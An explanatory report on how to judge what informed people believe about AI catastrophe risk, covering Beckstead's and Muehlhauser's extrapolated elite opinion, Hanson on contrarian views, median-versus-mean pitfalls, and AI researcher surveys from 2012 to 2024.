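# How to find out what informed people believe about AI risk: extrapolated elite opinion and expert surveys

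## What it means to ask what informed people believe

People who know a lot about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe for humanity. One of the two main ways to learn what informed people believe about this risk is to ask them, in surveys, interviews or forecasting tournaments. The other is to estimate what broadly trusted people would conclude if they saw the evidence and tried to be accurate. In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, named the second method "mildly extrapolated elite opinion".

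Both methods can help someone who has read the arguments, thinks advanced AI has, say, a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and wants to know whether informed people disagree. Individual statements won't settle the question, because they vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01%. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer and a Nobel laureate, told the BBC in September 2026 that it would not be unreasonable to put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at 10%, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the same month, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm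 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Answers also vary widely when more people are asked. When AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

### Why it matters whether a view is contrarian

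Here, a contrarian view is a factual belief that differs from that of the relevant informed group. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Contrarian Excuses* that "on average, contrarian views are less accurate than standard views." An outsider who knows only that a view is contrarian should therefore give it a lower probability than the standard view, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. Hanson argues that contrarians who want more credence should point to something that outsiders can check and that tends to be present when contrarians are right.

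Hanson thought that most contrarians offer excuses instead. Some complain that the standard experts are biased, which is usually true, but the contrarians may be just as biased. Others accept that agreement matters but count only the people who have studied their case in detail. Critics lose patience with that study sooner than advocates do, so most of the people counted are advocates, who can always disqualify a critic who did read everything for lacking the right background. Hanson wrote the post after an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Muehlhauser's institute. The second excuse is the main one to check for in any survey of AI safety specialists.

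He offered no tally of contrarian views and their fates, so the claim about averages rests on general plausibility. Readers of Muehlhauser's essay argued over it. One pointed out that past consensus was often wrong, for instance on the causes of disease. Another replied that people remember the overturned cases and forget the many that held up, such as the agreement among Greek natural philosophers that the earth is round. A third suggested that a belief's popularity is evidence only where its truth helped to make it popular. This matters for AI because researchers find out quickly whether a training method works but get no comparable feedback about the long-run effects of machines that nobody has built. Their agreement therefore deserves less weight on those effects than on training methods.

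Hanson allowed for exceptions. In *Prefer Contrarian Questions* he wrote that knowingly disagreeing with others makes people less accurate unless they have good reason to think they are more rational than those others, by which he meant that they listen harder to the information in other people's opinions. In *How to be a usually right contrarian* he recommended looking for places where the settled results of two fields contradict each other and siding with the field more likely to be right, a method that still relies on consensus while contradicting part of it.

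Muehlhauser took Hanson's remark as his starting point. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Is my view contrarian?*, divided the problem into three questions:

1. Is my view contrarian, and which group of experts decides that?
2. If it is contrarian, when do I have enough reason to think it correct anyway?
3. If it is correct, what can I give other people so that they accept it, or at least examine it at length?

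He tried to answer only whether a view is contrarian and left the other questions for later posts. One reader wondered why anyone needs the label "contrarian", since it adds no evidence for a person who already knows who believes what. The best reply in that discussion was only that knowing an idea will jar an audience helps in presenting it to them.

### Whose belief, and about what

Some apparent disagreements are about values. Muehlhauser's example was his own effective altruism, a commitment to using resources where they do the most good, which he considered more an unusual value judgement than an unusual view of the world. Similarly, two people may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but one may want to halt development while the other thinks the benefits are worth the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the write-up of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reports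 that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. That figure reflects both beliefs about danger and views about what society owes to whom, so it doesn't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

The question also requires choosing whose beliefs to count. An expert has specialist knowledge of the question, while an elite, in Muehlhauser's sense, is someone whose general judgement many people have reason to trust because of success in business, science or some other competitive field. Experts do not necessarily have a record of accurate forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated the harms of AI, admitted people with two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to AI governance and risk. These are sensible criteria for finding people who know the literature, but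 neither requires accurate past predictions. Muehlhauser distinguished "scholastic experts", who know the arguments on a topic, from people who perform reliably better on representative tasks, and he counted himself among the former.

Who becomes an expert also depends on what people believed beforehand. Muehlhauser, an atheist, noted that most specialists in the arguments for God's existence are theists, but that nearly all of them were theists before they knew the arguments. Among philosophers in general, 72.8% are atheists. A reader objected that the same problem applies to AI, because people who do not fear it seldom specialize in its dangers, so the specialists will be people who do. Another reader disagreed, saying that nobody raises children to fear unfriendly AI and that people have to meet the arguments before they can believe them. Someone replied that most people have seen *The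 Terminator*. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the arguments made specialists worry or whether they studied the arguments because they were already worried.

Even among technical researchers, the answer depends on which group is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than those at the leading AI companies. So few interviews give only a hint of the size of the gap, but they are enough to show that a description of "what AI researchers think" is incomplete unless it specifies which researchers.

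What people say in public can differ from what they believe. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 over what he saw as irresponsible development, MPR News reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" (quoted in International Business Times), but that the same people told him in private they were afraid. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, backed part of this, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return*. His remark supports Coxon's account of what staff believe, but doesn't show that executives tell reporters one thing and colleagues another, and "could" is compatible with a probability of 1%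 or 50%. Business Today also describes company leaders as speaking more openly in recent months, so public statements can change even when private beliefs don't.

Finally, what a person believes now may differ from her extrapolated opinion, which is what she would believe after seeing more evidence and trying to be accurate. People on both sides of the AI debate appeal to extrapolated opinion. More than half of the 671 researchers AI Impacts asked in 2023 thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. They were in effect predicting that worried people would worry less if they learned more. Muehlhauser's impression was that AI researchers had usually read little about AI's long-term effects, so it is unclear what they would believe if they read more.

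### Looking for worrying patterns

Muehlhauser had no concise definition of a contrarian view and did not think finding one mattered much. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, agreed with him in an email exchange and proposed looking instead for patterns of disagreement that should worry the person who holds the view. Karnofsky would worry if most people who had studied a subject more than he had, and whose general way of thinking seemed similar to his, thought he was wrong about it. He would worry less if most people who had spent their lives on the subject thought he was "bonkers" but had worked within a clearly dysfunctional system with a bad track record. He also considered how strong the disagreement was, and found it more worrying if most smart people thought he was bonkers than if they merely thought he was wrong.

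The woman at 30% can apply this more easily than a definition. Many AI researchers would say that her number is too high. Few could call it absurd, since about a quarter of those surveyed in AI Impacts' latest round gave 25% or more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The weakness of Karnofsky's test is that somebody has to decide that a field is dysfunctional, and a contrarian who decides this about her own critics is close to making Hanson's first excuse. Hanson's explanation for this temptation, published in HuffPost, is that contrarians give themselves too much benefit of the doubt about how much they care about accuracy.

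### Median and mean

Most studies summarize many probabilities as one number, usually the median or the mean, and the two can be very different. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 81 / 5 = 16.2%. This invented example has the same median and mean as the answers AI Impacts collected from 1,321 researchers in 2023.

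If the most worried of the five moves from 60% to 100%, the mean rises to 24.2% and the median stays at 5%. If instead the middle person moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles while the mean rises by only one point, to 17.2%. Similarly, in the real survey, the median rose from 5% to 10% between the 2023 round and the next one, answered in December 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A headline could accurately report either a doubling or a small rise in the estimated risk.

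The woman's estimate of 30% is six times the median of the five estimates, less than twice their mean, and higher than four of them. She learns most from the last comparison. The spread of estimates matters even more if opinion falls into camps, as *The Economics of p(doom)* describes, with some experts regarding AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. For example, if three people say 1% and two say 60%, the mean is 24.6%, which none of them believes.

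### Extinction, existential catastrophe and "extremely bad"

Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects, for example because machines take all the power and keep it. "Extremely bad outcome" is vaguer, so each respondent has to decide what it covers.

AI Impacts used more than one of these wordings in 2023. The 16.2% above was researchers' mean probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts also asked researchers to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. It is odd that this mean was lower, because "extremely bad" should cover nearly everything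 in the first wording, and the assumption about machines ought to raise the answer. Perhaps dividing 100% among several outcomes reminds people of the good ones. A reader who swaps one mean for the other nearly halves or doubles the estimated risk, although the median was 5% for both questions.

Different deadlines also make estimates hard to compare. Hinton's 10% and the latest survey median of 10% are estimates of different things. Hinton was speaking of the death of all humans within ten years, while the survey question included disempowerment and set no date. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six, for all causes together, as a probability of human extinction by 2100, whereas Ord's book *The Precipice* gave it for existential catastrophe. Respondents' values can also affect their answers. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*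 suggested that some respondents might think severe disempowerment a good thing, before noticing that the questions being compared also had different time limits.

### Reliability, bias and usefulness

Methods that produce such numbers can be judged by three standards. The first is reliability, which is whether repeating the method would give the same answer. Muehlhauser cited two polls, taken two years apart at conferences on the foundations of quantum physics, that asked when there would be a working and useful quantum computer. The share expecting one within 25 years fell from 51% to 31%, while the share choosing 50 to 100 years rose from zero to 21%. The conferences presumably drew different people, but that is part of the problem with citing such a poll as "what physicists think". Answers to the extinction-or-disempowerment question were more consistent, with a mean of 15.7% among 149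 researchers in 2022 and 16.2% in the far larger 2023 sample, and the same median in both. Over the same period, the researchers' median estimate for when machines will outdo people at every task moved from 2059 to 2047, though a change between rounds can also mean that people have learned something.

Bias is error in a predictable direction. A survey can misreport what AI researchers believe, and the researchers can be wrong about AI. Nobody can yet check whether the researchers are wrong, so most evidence of bias comes from changing the procedure and seeing whether the answers change. AI Impacts asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others for the probability by certain fixed dates. The first format gave 17 years and the second 34, and earlier surveys had found the gap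 too. A result can therefore be both reliable and biased, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* leaves open which format is closer to the truth. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported another objection, that building a question around extinction influences the answers.

The other main source of bias is who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a close variant of the AI Impacts question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject, and their mean answer before it began was 50.5%. The changed wording, the multiple-choice format and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap from 16.2%, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are not a random sample. Surveys of researchers have a milder form of this problem. Only about 10% of those invited to AI Impacts' latest round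 responded, and its organisers think it under-represents the leading companies, whose staff now publish less in the venues from which the survey drew its names, as Portfolio explains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

A result is useful if it helps someone place her own view. If her estimate is 30% and the median is 10%, she learns that she is above most researchers, and she can see from the share who gave 25% or more that many others also gave high estimates. Both figures help only if her idea of a catastrophe matches the one in the question and she has reason to trust the people who answered. Even a perfectly reliable and unbiased survey of researchers who had thought about the question for ten minutes would not show her what they would say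 after reading what she has read.

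## Estimating what trusted people would think if they knew more

The woman who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% can look up researchers' survey answers, but those answers don't show whether the researchers would agree with her if they had read what she has. In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), an essay on the online rationality forum LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Beckstead advised people to believe what "a broad coalition of trustworthy people" would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He called these people's combined reasoning standards "elite common sense" and credited many of the essay's ideas to Karnofsky.

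This is different from believing whatever most elites believe. On Beckstead's account, a person can go on disagreeing with trustworthy people if she has reason to think they would come round once they had her evidence. She takes three steps:

1. Find out what trustworthy people believe about the question now.
2. Identify the information and analysis that she can bring to it.
3. Work out what trustworthy people would make of that material, and adopt a similar view.

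A prior is the probability a person starts from before she gets new evidence. Beckstead wanted people to take elite opinion as their prior and to weigh new evidence by elite standards. In an example he gave, elites put the odds of a claim at 1 to 100, and someone then observes something she considers 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. By her own standards, the odds are now even. But if elites would consider the observation only five times more likely, the odds are 5 to 100, a probability of just under 5%, and Beckstead would have her use that figure. He admitted that nobody can write down the elites' full prior or calculate their updates, and he did no calculations with the framework himself.

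### Whose judgement counts

Beckstead suggested several signs of general trustworthiness: IQ, success in business or academia, respected intellectual achievements, wide acceptance as an authority, and success in any competitive field that rewards good predictions and decisions. He cared less about the exact list than about using signs that many people should accept. The people who impress us often share our strengths and blind spots, so averaging their opinions with ours doesn't remove the errors we have in common.

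The method takes account of experts through the trust elites place in them. Elites defer to physicists about physics and to doctors about medicine, give economists partial weight, and give sociologists and philosophers less. Anyone using the method has to know whom elites trust as well as what elites think. One reader of the essay gave the example of lung disease. Most people have no opinion about it but would recommend a doctor, the doctor would recommend a specialist, and the specialist would recommend the leading people in the field, whom most people could not have named.

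Choosing the group involves a trade-off between how trustworthy its members are and how well the analyst knows what they think. Beckstead could guess what the 20 smartest people he had met would say, but they were few and probably shared his biases. He could also have chosen the ten most-cited people in each of ten academic disciplines, 100 respected business figures and 100 heads of state. That group would be larger and more varied, but he hadn't dealt with such people enough to know what they would think. As a rough guide, he suggested that readers use the top tenth of people with an education equivalent to the Ivy League's. He thought the exact choice seldom matters much, because most people defer to others more trustworthy than themselves. But he didn't test this, and he listed how much the choice matters among the questions for others to investigate.

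He had no settled view on how to combine the opinions either. He suspected that straight averages give cranks too much influence, since one extreme answer can move a mean a long way, so he would discount outliers. A reader accused him of preferring conformity to truth and said that people should urgently investigate outlying opinions. He later agreed that exploring a disagreement is probably more important than getting the short-term answer right. This matters a lot for AI risk because an analyst who discards the most extreme estimates will often discard the views of the people who have spent the longest on the subject.

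### Conclusions, reasons and persuasion

Beckstead gave more weight to people's conclusions than to their stated reasons, because people can be right without knowing why. He repeated a story about a folk remedy in Java for children with night blindness. Villagers dripped the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into the child's eyes and then fed the child the rest of the liver, though they didn't consider the meal part of the treatment. The meal helped because liver is rich in vitamin A. A visitor who refuted the villagers' theory about eye drops would still have been wrong to stop the practice.

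Beckstead also took a point from Jonah Sinick, whose conversations with him helped shape the essay. Capable people often hold a belief for many weak reasons but mention only one when asked, so refuting that reason should only slightly lower confidence in the belief. Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, took the opposite approach and wrote that he "never cared much about others' conclusions", only about the reasoning behind them. Beckstead conceded that Dalio's approach may suit exceptionally able people who are already in touch with elite common sense.

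The Java story gives little support for trusting unexplained opinions about AI catastrophe. People kept using the remedy for generations because children got better, but opinions about the long-run effects of AI get no such feedback. Sinick's point applies better to AI, since a computer scientist who gives one poor reason for not worrying may have several other reasons.

To test an unusual view, Beckstead recommended trying to convince a broad range of impressive people by rational means. Winning an argument is not enough. The world's smartest creationist would out-argue an ordinary high-school student who believes in evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that some people could out-argue him on either side. It is also easier to tell whether someone changed her mind than who won an argument, since both sides often think they won.

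A reader asked Beckstead whether the following procedure would work. Someone who knows one theoretical argument for an economic policy, and no counterarguments, tells it to as representative a sample of elites as she can find. Nearly all of them quickly become confident that the policy is right, so she does too. Beckstead said yes. He had done something similar in conversation with people who owned actively managed funds. When he told them the case for index funds, which track the market, and that economists strongly supported it, some of them switched.

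The index-fund case suits the method because economists already agreed and the investors hadn't heard their view. The policy example is riskier, because people who hear only one side may be persuaded only because they haven't heard the other, and may change their minds again when they meet a good objection. Experiments can test whether people's views on AI change when they hear more.

### Muehlhauser's adaptation

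Beckstead wanted to know what to believe, while Muehlhauser, in *Is my view contrarian?*, wanted to know whether his view of AI was unusual. He needed a group to compare himself with, and first considered AI researchers. A poll of the 100 most-cited AI authors suggested that his view was "somewhat out of sync" with theirs, although he had not yet read the full paper. But he doubted that they were the right group, because he thought they had read little about long-term effects.

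Muehlhauser then considered what he called "AGI impact experts", people who study the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He could not say who belonged to this group, because the subject had no standard credential. The most likely candidates were scholastic experts like himself, who had no special record of predicting even short-term events in technology and world politics. They might also expect AGI too early, since people who think it is far off seldom choose to study it for a living. He wanted teams of superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, to start forecasting long-term questions as soon as possible, because the results would take so long to come in.

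Since neither group would do, he borrowed Beckstead's approach. He renamed it "mildly extrapolated elite opinion" because he found "elite common sense" a confusing name for a method that extrapolates from what elites think now. The extrapolation is mild in that the analyst imagines only that elites have her evidence and want to be accurate. She doesn't imagine that they know everything or can rewrite their own minds to reason better, because then the method would amount to asking what is true.

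Muehlhauser cited an earlier proposal of this kind, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's "ideal speech situation", in which free and equal people discuss a question without limit. Habermas idealized the conditions of the discussion, whereas Muehlhauser imagined people much as they are but with more information.

He didn't settle how to decide who is trustworthy, how to extrapolate their opinions, or how to weight the results, and he said the method might turn out even harder to use than expert consensus. In practice he did something simpler instead. If there was a fairly obvious and reasonably trustworthy expert group, he tried to find out its consensus and called his own view contrarian if it differed. If there was no such group, he basically gave up on the question and stayed very uncertain about how contrarian he was. He then estimated whether the view was correct by combining several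 methods.

### The method in symbols

Neither Beckstead nor Muehlhauser wrote the method as a formula, and the notation here is not theirs. Suppose the group has n members. Person i now gives a claim the probability pᵢ and would give it qᵢ after seeing the analyst's evidence and trying to be accurate. The shift is sᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ. Each person has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The extrapolated opinion of the group is then

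T = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

and, because each qᵢ equals pᵢ + sᵢ,

T = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) + (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ).

The first bracket is the group's average opinion today, which a good survey can measure. The second is the average shift, which the analyst has to guess unless she can show people the evidence and ask them again. Beckstead would have her adopt T as her own probability, while Muehlhauser would have her compare T with the probability she already holds and consider her view contrarian if the gap is large. The problems Muehlhauser left open include trustworthiness and weighting, which concern the w's, and extrapolation, which concerns the s's. A weighted average is only one way to combine opinions, and Beckstead was inclined to look at voting methods.

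In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky pressed Beckstead to give a number for the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch of reality. Beckstead started from a poll at a physics meeting in which 18% of 33 respondents favoured many worlds, or odds of 18 to 82 (about 0.22 to 1). He multiplied those odds by somewhere between 5 and 30 to account for his sense of the arguments and the leanings of people who impressed him, which gave him a probability of roughly 50% to 85%.

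Both parts of this estimate were shaky. Another reader doubted that the poll was a fair sample and passed on a remark that the winning interpretation depends on who organizes the conference. Beckstead then added that he wasn't sure what his framework implied, and that he wouldn't have been surprised if it meant staying close to the physicists' own distribution of answers. T would be 18% with no shift and perhaps 85% if he guessed the shift correctly. Yudkowsky, who was more than 99% sure that single-world theories are false, said he was essentially content with an approach that allowed someone to reach 85% after moderate study.

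### Muehlhauser's view of AI, step by step

In 2014 Muehlhauser thought the overall long-term impact of AGI would be "most likely, extremely bad". He gave no probability, so this report uses 60% purely for illustration.

He would start by finding out what trusted people believed at the time. Even this was difficult, because many business leaders, scientists and officials had probably never considered the question and would have had to make up an answer on the spot. Suppose the analyst nevertheless settles on ten trusted people, weighted equally, who each put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10%.

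Next she sets out the evidence. She might use an argument like the one a participant gave in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which is about Muehlhauser's institute. The participant argued that the easiest and fastest route to AGI is probably a messy combination of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms, and that anyone who had safety in mind from the start would build something very different. If so, the first developers to reach AGI are likely to have a system that is hard to make safe. The trusted people would also need to see the case for doubting that AI researchers are experts on long-run effects, since that affects whom they will defer to.

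The last step is to guess how they would react, and two careful analysts could disagree here. One thinks the argument is easy to follow and that most people who sit down with it will take it seriously. She guesses that six of the ten would rise to 60% and four would stay at 10%:

T = 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%.

The other analyst expects the ten to ask what AI researchers make of the argument, find that most are not alarmed, and largely defer to them. He guesses that all ten would raise their estimates to 15%, so T = 15%. Muehlhauser's 60% is 20 points above the first analyst's estimate and 45 above the second's. The first analyst expects six of the ten to share Muehlhauser's view, while the second expects none to come close to it.

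The analysts agree about every p and disagree only about s, so a larger survey of what the ten believe today would not settle their disagreement. They could make progress by showing the evidence to people like the ten and asking them again, or by checking which analyst has the better record of guessing other people's opinions.

Commenters on Beckstead's essay disagreed in much this way. Sinick thought the world's elites would do a good job of navigating AI risk. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that the AI elite had very little motivation to find good answers about it. Beckstead did not discuss this case in the essay, but he did discuss the more unusual views of the LessWrong and effective altruism communities, among which worry about AI was prominent. He suspected that elites would take these communities more seriously if they knew more, though not seriously enough to justify high confidence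 in such views. That guess is closer to the second analyst's. A commenter observed that, in the short term, disputes about what elites would come to believe are a main obstacle to using the method.

Muehlhauser's practical rule gives a less definite result: he saw no obvious expert group, so the rule left him uncertain, and he said only that his view was "plausibly" contrarian. He had the impression that he was unusually pessimistic even among people who had thought long and hard about AGI and seemed to him to reason well. This is some evidence, but he had picked those people by his own judgement, which Beckstead had warned against.

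### Experts who keep their opinions to themselves

So far the analyst has known p. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, replied to Beckstead with a case in which she doesn't. Dai wasn't involved in the case and described it as he understood it from his reading. The companies behind Blu-ray discs bought a copy-protection system called BD+ from a respected cryptography firm for several million dollars. An industry analyst said it would take ten years to crack, and several film studios cited BD+ as their reason for choosing Blu-ray over a rival format. Someone broke BD+ within about a month of the first protected discs going on sale.

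Dai believed that most cryptographers privately considered such systems hopeless, but the executives never heard this. The sellers had no reason to tell them. Other consultants couldn't break the system themselves and may have been embarrassed to say that somebody else probably could. Dai concluded that people should treat elite opinion as evidence rather than use it directly as a prior. The executives should have asked whether they would have received the same reassuring reports even if a few specialists could easily break the system.

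Suppose consultants report "I can't break it" 90% of the time when the system is secure, and 80% of the time when a handful of specialists could break it easily. An executive who starts at even odds should then put the chance that the system is secure at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, which is barely higher than the 50% he started with. Dai warned that this kind of reasoning makes it too easy for people with biases of their own to explain away elite opinion.

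Beckstead replied that the executives could still have used his method by presenting their plan to a broad group of smart people, few of whom would have been cryptographers. If the group gave the wrong answer, he said, then elite common sense was wrong on this occasion, and it wasn't clear that the executives could have done better. Dai answered that such a group would only have told them to hire expert consultants, which they had done. Dai's argument seems stronger, because Beckstead showed that the method was usable in the Blu-ray case but not that it would have helped.

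The same difficulty arises with AI whenever the people who know most about a system have a reason to sound reassuring or alarming. An analyst who takes their public statements as p will start from the wrong number, even before she estimates how much their views would shift.

### Choosing the elite afterwards

Yudkowsky thought that Beckstead's reply to Dai changed the procedure. The obvious group for a question about copy protection was the best cryptographers, but Beckstead now wanted a broad coalition of smart people. Yudkowsky worried that Beckstead preferred the coalition because it might have produced the right answer in this case. He called this "No True Elite", after the fallacy in which someone protects a claim about Scotsmen by saying that any counterexample is not a true Scotsman.

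Choosing whom to count as trusted can change T greatly, even if nobody's opinion changes. On the first analyst's guesses, six of the ten trusted people would end at 60% and four at 10%. Someone who wants Muehlhauser to look mainstream can find a reason to trust only the six, which makes T 60%, while his critic can find a reason to trust only the four, which makes T 10%.

Beckstead answered that people should generally pick their indicators of trustworthiness in advance and stick with them. Yudkowsky had imagined selecting the physicists who accept many worlds and asking only them about AI. Beckstead said this would break his rules, because accepting many worlds isn't a sign of trustworthiness that many people recognize. He said he was following his essay's definition of elites in the Blu-ray case, and that if the executives had known what cryptographers thought, elites would have told them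 to defer to the cryptographers.

Yudkowsky would have preferred plainer advice, which was to make a best guess about who the elites are and how far to trust them, take their opinion as a starting point, and update. On cryptography, he would have started by asking Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert. Beckstead was willing to let analysts set the standard for membership in the elite almost as high as they liked, provided they understood how the group thinks, used indicators that many people would accept, and did not cherry-pick. Yudkowsky said he might simply agree with that kind of advice.

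An analyst who fixes the indicators in advance can't adjust the group until it gives the answer she wants, but she can still choose indicators whose effect she foresees. By 2014, anyone following the AI debate could guess that "has written about long-term AI outcomes" would produce a more worried group than "has many citations in AI", so even if she announced either one beforehand, she would still be partly choosing her result. She would do better to report T for several reasonable groups.

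### Compared with whom?

Critics also told Beckstead that elites are often wrong. He agreed, but said that someone who proposes to ignore them needs reason to think she is more reliable. If people turned out to be much worse at pricing financial derivatives than anyone thought, that would give an individual no reason to trust her own prices unless the error affected her less than it affected the market. Similarly, someone who says that people are bad at philosophy still has to show that her own hunches are better before she follows them. She could justify disagreeing with most elites about farm subsidies, for example, by arguing that economists understand the subject better, that elites would accept this if they saw the evidence, and that she knows what economists think.

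Some critics pointed out that the most successful people often ignore conventional wisdom. Beckstead compared them to gamblers, among whom the biggest winners and the biggest losers both probably made the riskiest bets. He recommended thinking independently, keeping a separate record of what elites would conclude from the same evidence, and acting on the elites' conclusion when it conflicts with one's own.

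Yudkowsky tried to supply a comparison, using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He thought physicists had failed to accept it despite a clear-cut case. Since most people would expect elites to be at their best in physics, he expected them to do worse on AI, where the questions also require philosophical reasoning, people who are wrong aren't promptly corrected, and researchers who decide their work should slow down may put their careers at risk. Sinick replied that great physicists had thought about the question for decades without agreeing, and that confidence above 99% was far too high for an argument that few qualified opponents had checked.

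Beckstead replied that experiments can almost never distinguish between the interpretations of quantum mechanics, so physicists lose little by being wrong, and that people might reason better if the fate of the world depended on the answer. This is in tension with his own essay, where he expected people to try hardest to be accurate when accuracy serves their present interests, and not necessarily when the rewards and penalties are very distant. In 2013 most people would have seen the consequences of advanced AI as that distant. Yudkowsky's example doesn't settle the matter either, because it counts against elites only for someone who already agrees with him about quantum mechanics.

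### Where the method is weakest

Beckstead thought his approach was weakest in two kinds of case. In one, a person could gain a lot and lose little by ignoring elites, and she would find out reasonably soon whether she was right. Many start-ups and scientific hypotheses are like this, and he thought it sensible to bet on a few of them without persuading elites first. A belief about AI catastrophe isn't like this, because nobody can check it soon and acting on it could do a lot of harm, whether the belief is that catastrophe is likely or that it's unlikely.

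The other kind of case involves people who are unwilling to consider arguments carefully and try to be accurate. Beckstead's examples were religion and politics. He took some comfort in the thought that people are careless mainly where accuracy matters little to them, so the method fails where good reasoning is relatively unimportant. A reader pointed out that Beckstead mostly wanted to apply the method to charity and to policies with long-run effects, where an individual gains little in the short run from being right, so by his own logic it should work less well there. Beckstead accepted that this was a real consideration, but replied that people's present interests include their concern for others and for humanity's future, and that GiveWell had reached conclusions about doing good that won wide support.

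Another reader described the hardest cases as those in which respected elites "mostly just giggle at a claim" and won't discuss it. The analyst then knows that p is close to zero but cannot observe q. Beckstead took the giggling as evidence that careful thought about the claim would not serve the elites' current concerns. They might not care about the outcomes at stake, they might doubt that any amount of thinking would change their probability enough to affect a decision, or perhaps nobody had shown them a promising way to find out more. The size of the shift from p to q could depend on the reason, since elites who have never heard the argument put well might move a long way once they do, while those who think no evidence could matter may stay near zero even after reading everything.

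## Asking AI researchers and safety specialists directly

Any estimate of what AI researchers would think if they knew more has to start from what they think now, and several teams have surveyed them. AI safety specialists give much higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers in general. In both groups, the estimates also depend on how the question is worded and who replies.

### The surveys from 2012 to 2024

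Muehlhauser's evidence that he disagreed with leading AI researchers came from a poll by the Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied. They were asked to assume that machines will at some point be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

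People from the AGI conferences gave the worst outcome a 24% chance, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors. Since 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences, the 18% largely reflects people who had already taken an interest in AGI. They also expected such machines sooner. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a late version of the paper on the poll, reports that their median respondent saw an even chance by 2040, while the medians for the other groups fell between 2048 and 2050. The 8% better represents leading researchers, but only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied.

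AI Impacts, whose surveys Katja Grace leads, chose a clearer population for its first survey in 2016. It invited people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. It did the same in 2022 and added four more venues in 2023. The fourth round went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That page calls the survey the largest of its time, although it lists 2,778 respondents for the previous round. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people answered the fourth round, but AI Impacts dropped 472 of them because it had invited them by mistake.

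| Survey | Population | Invited | Answered | Risk question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, including AGI conferences and most-cited authors | 549 | 170 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming the machines exist | Mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 1,634 | 352 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming the machines exist | Median 5% |
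| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | About 4,270 | 738 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | About 20,000 | 2,778 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 kept) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

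AI Impacts added the question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which sets no date, in 2022.

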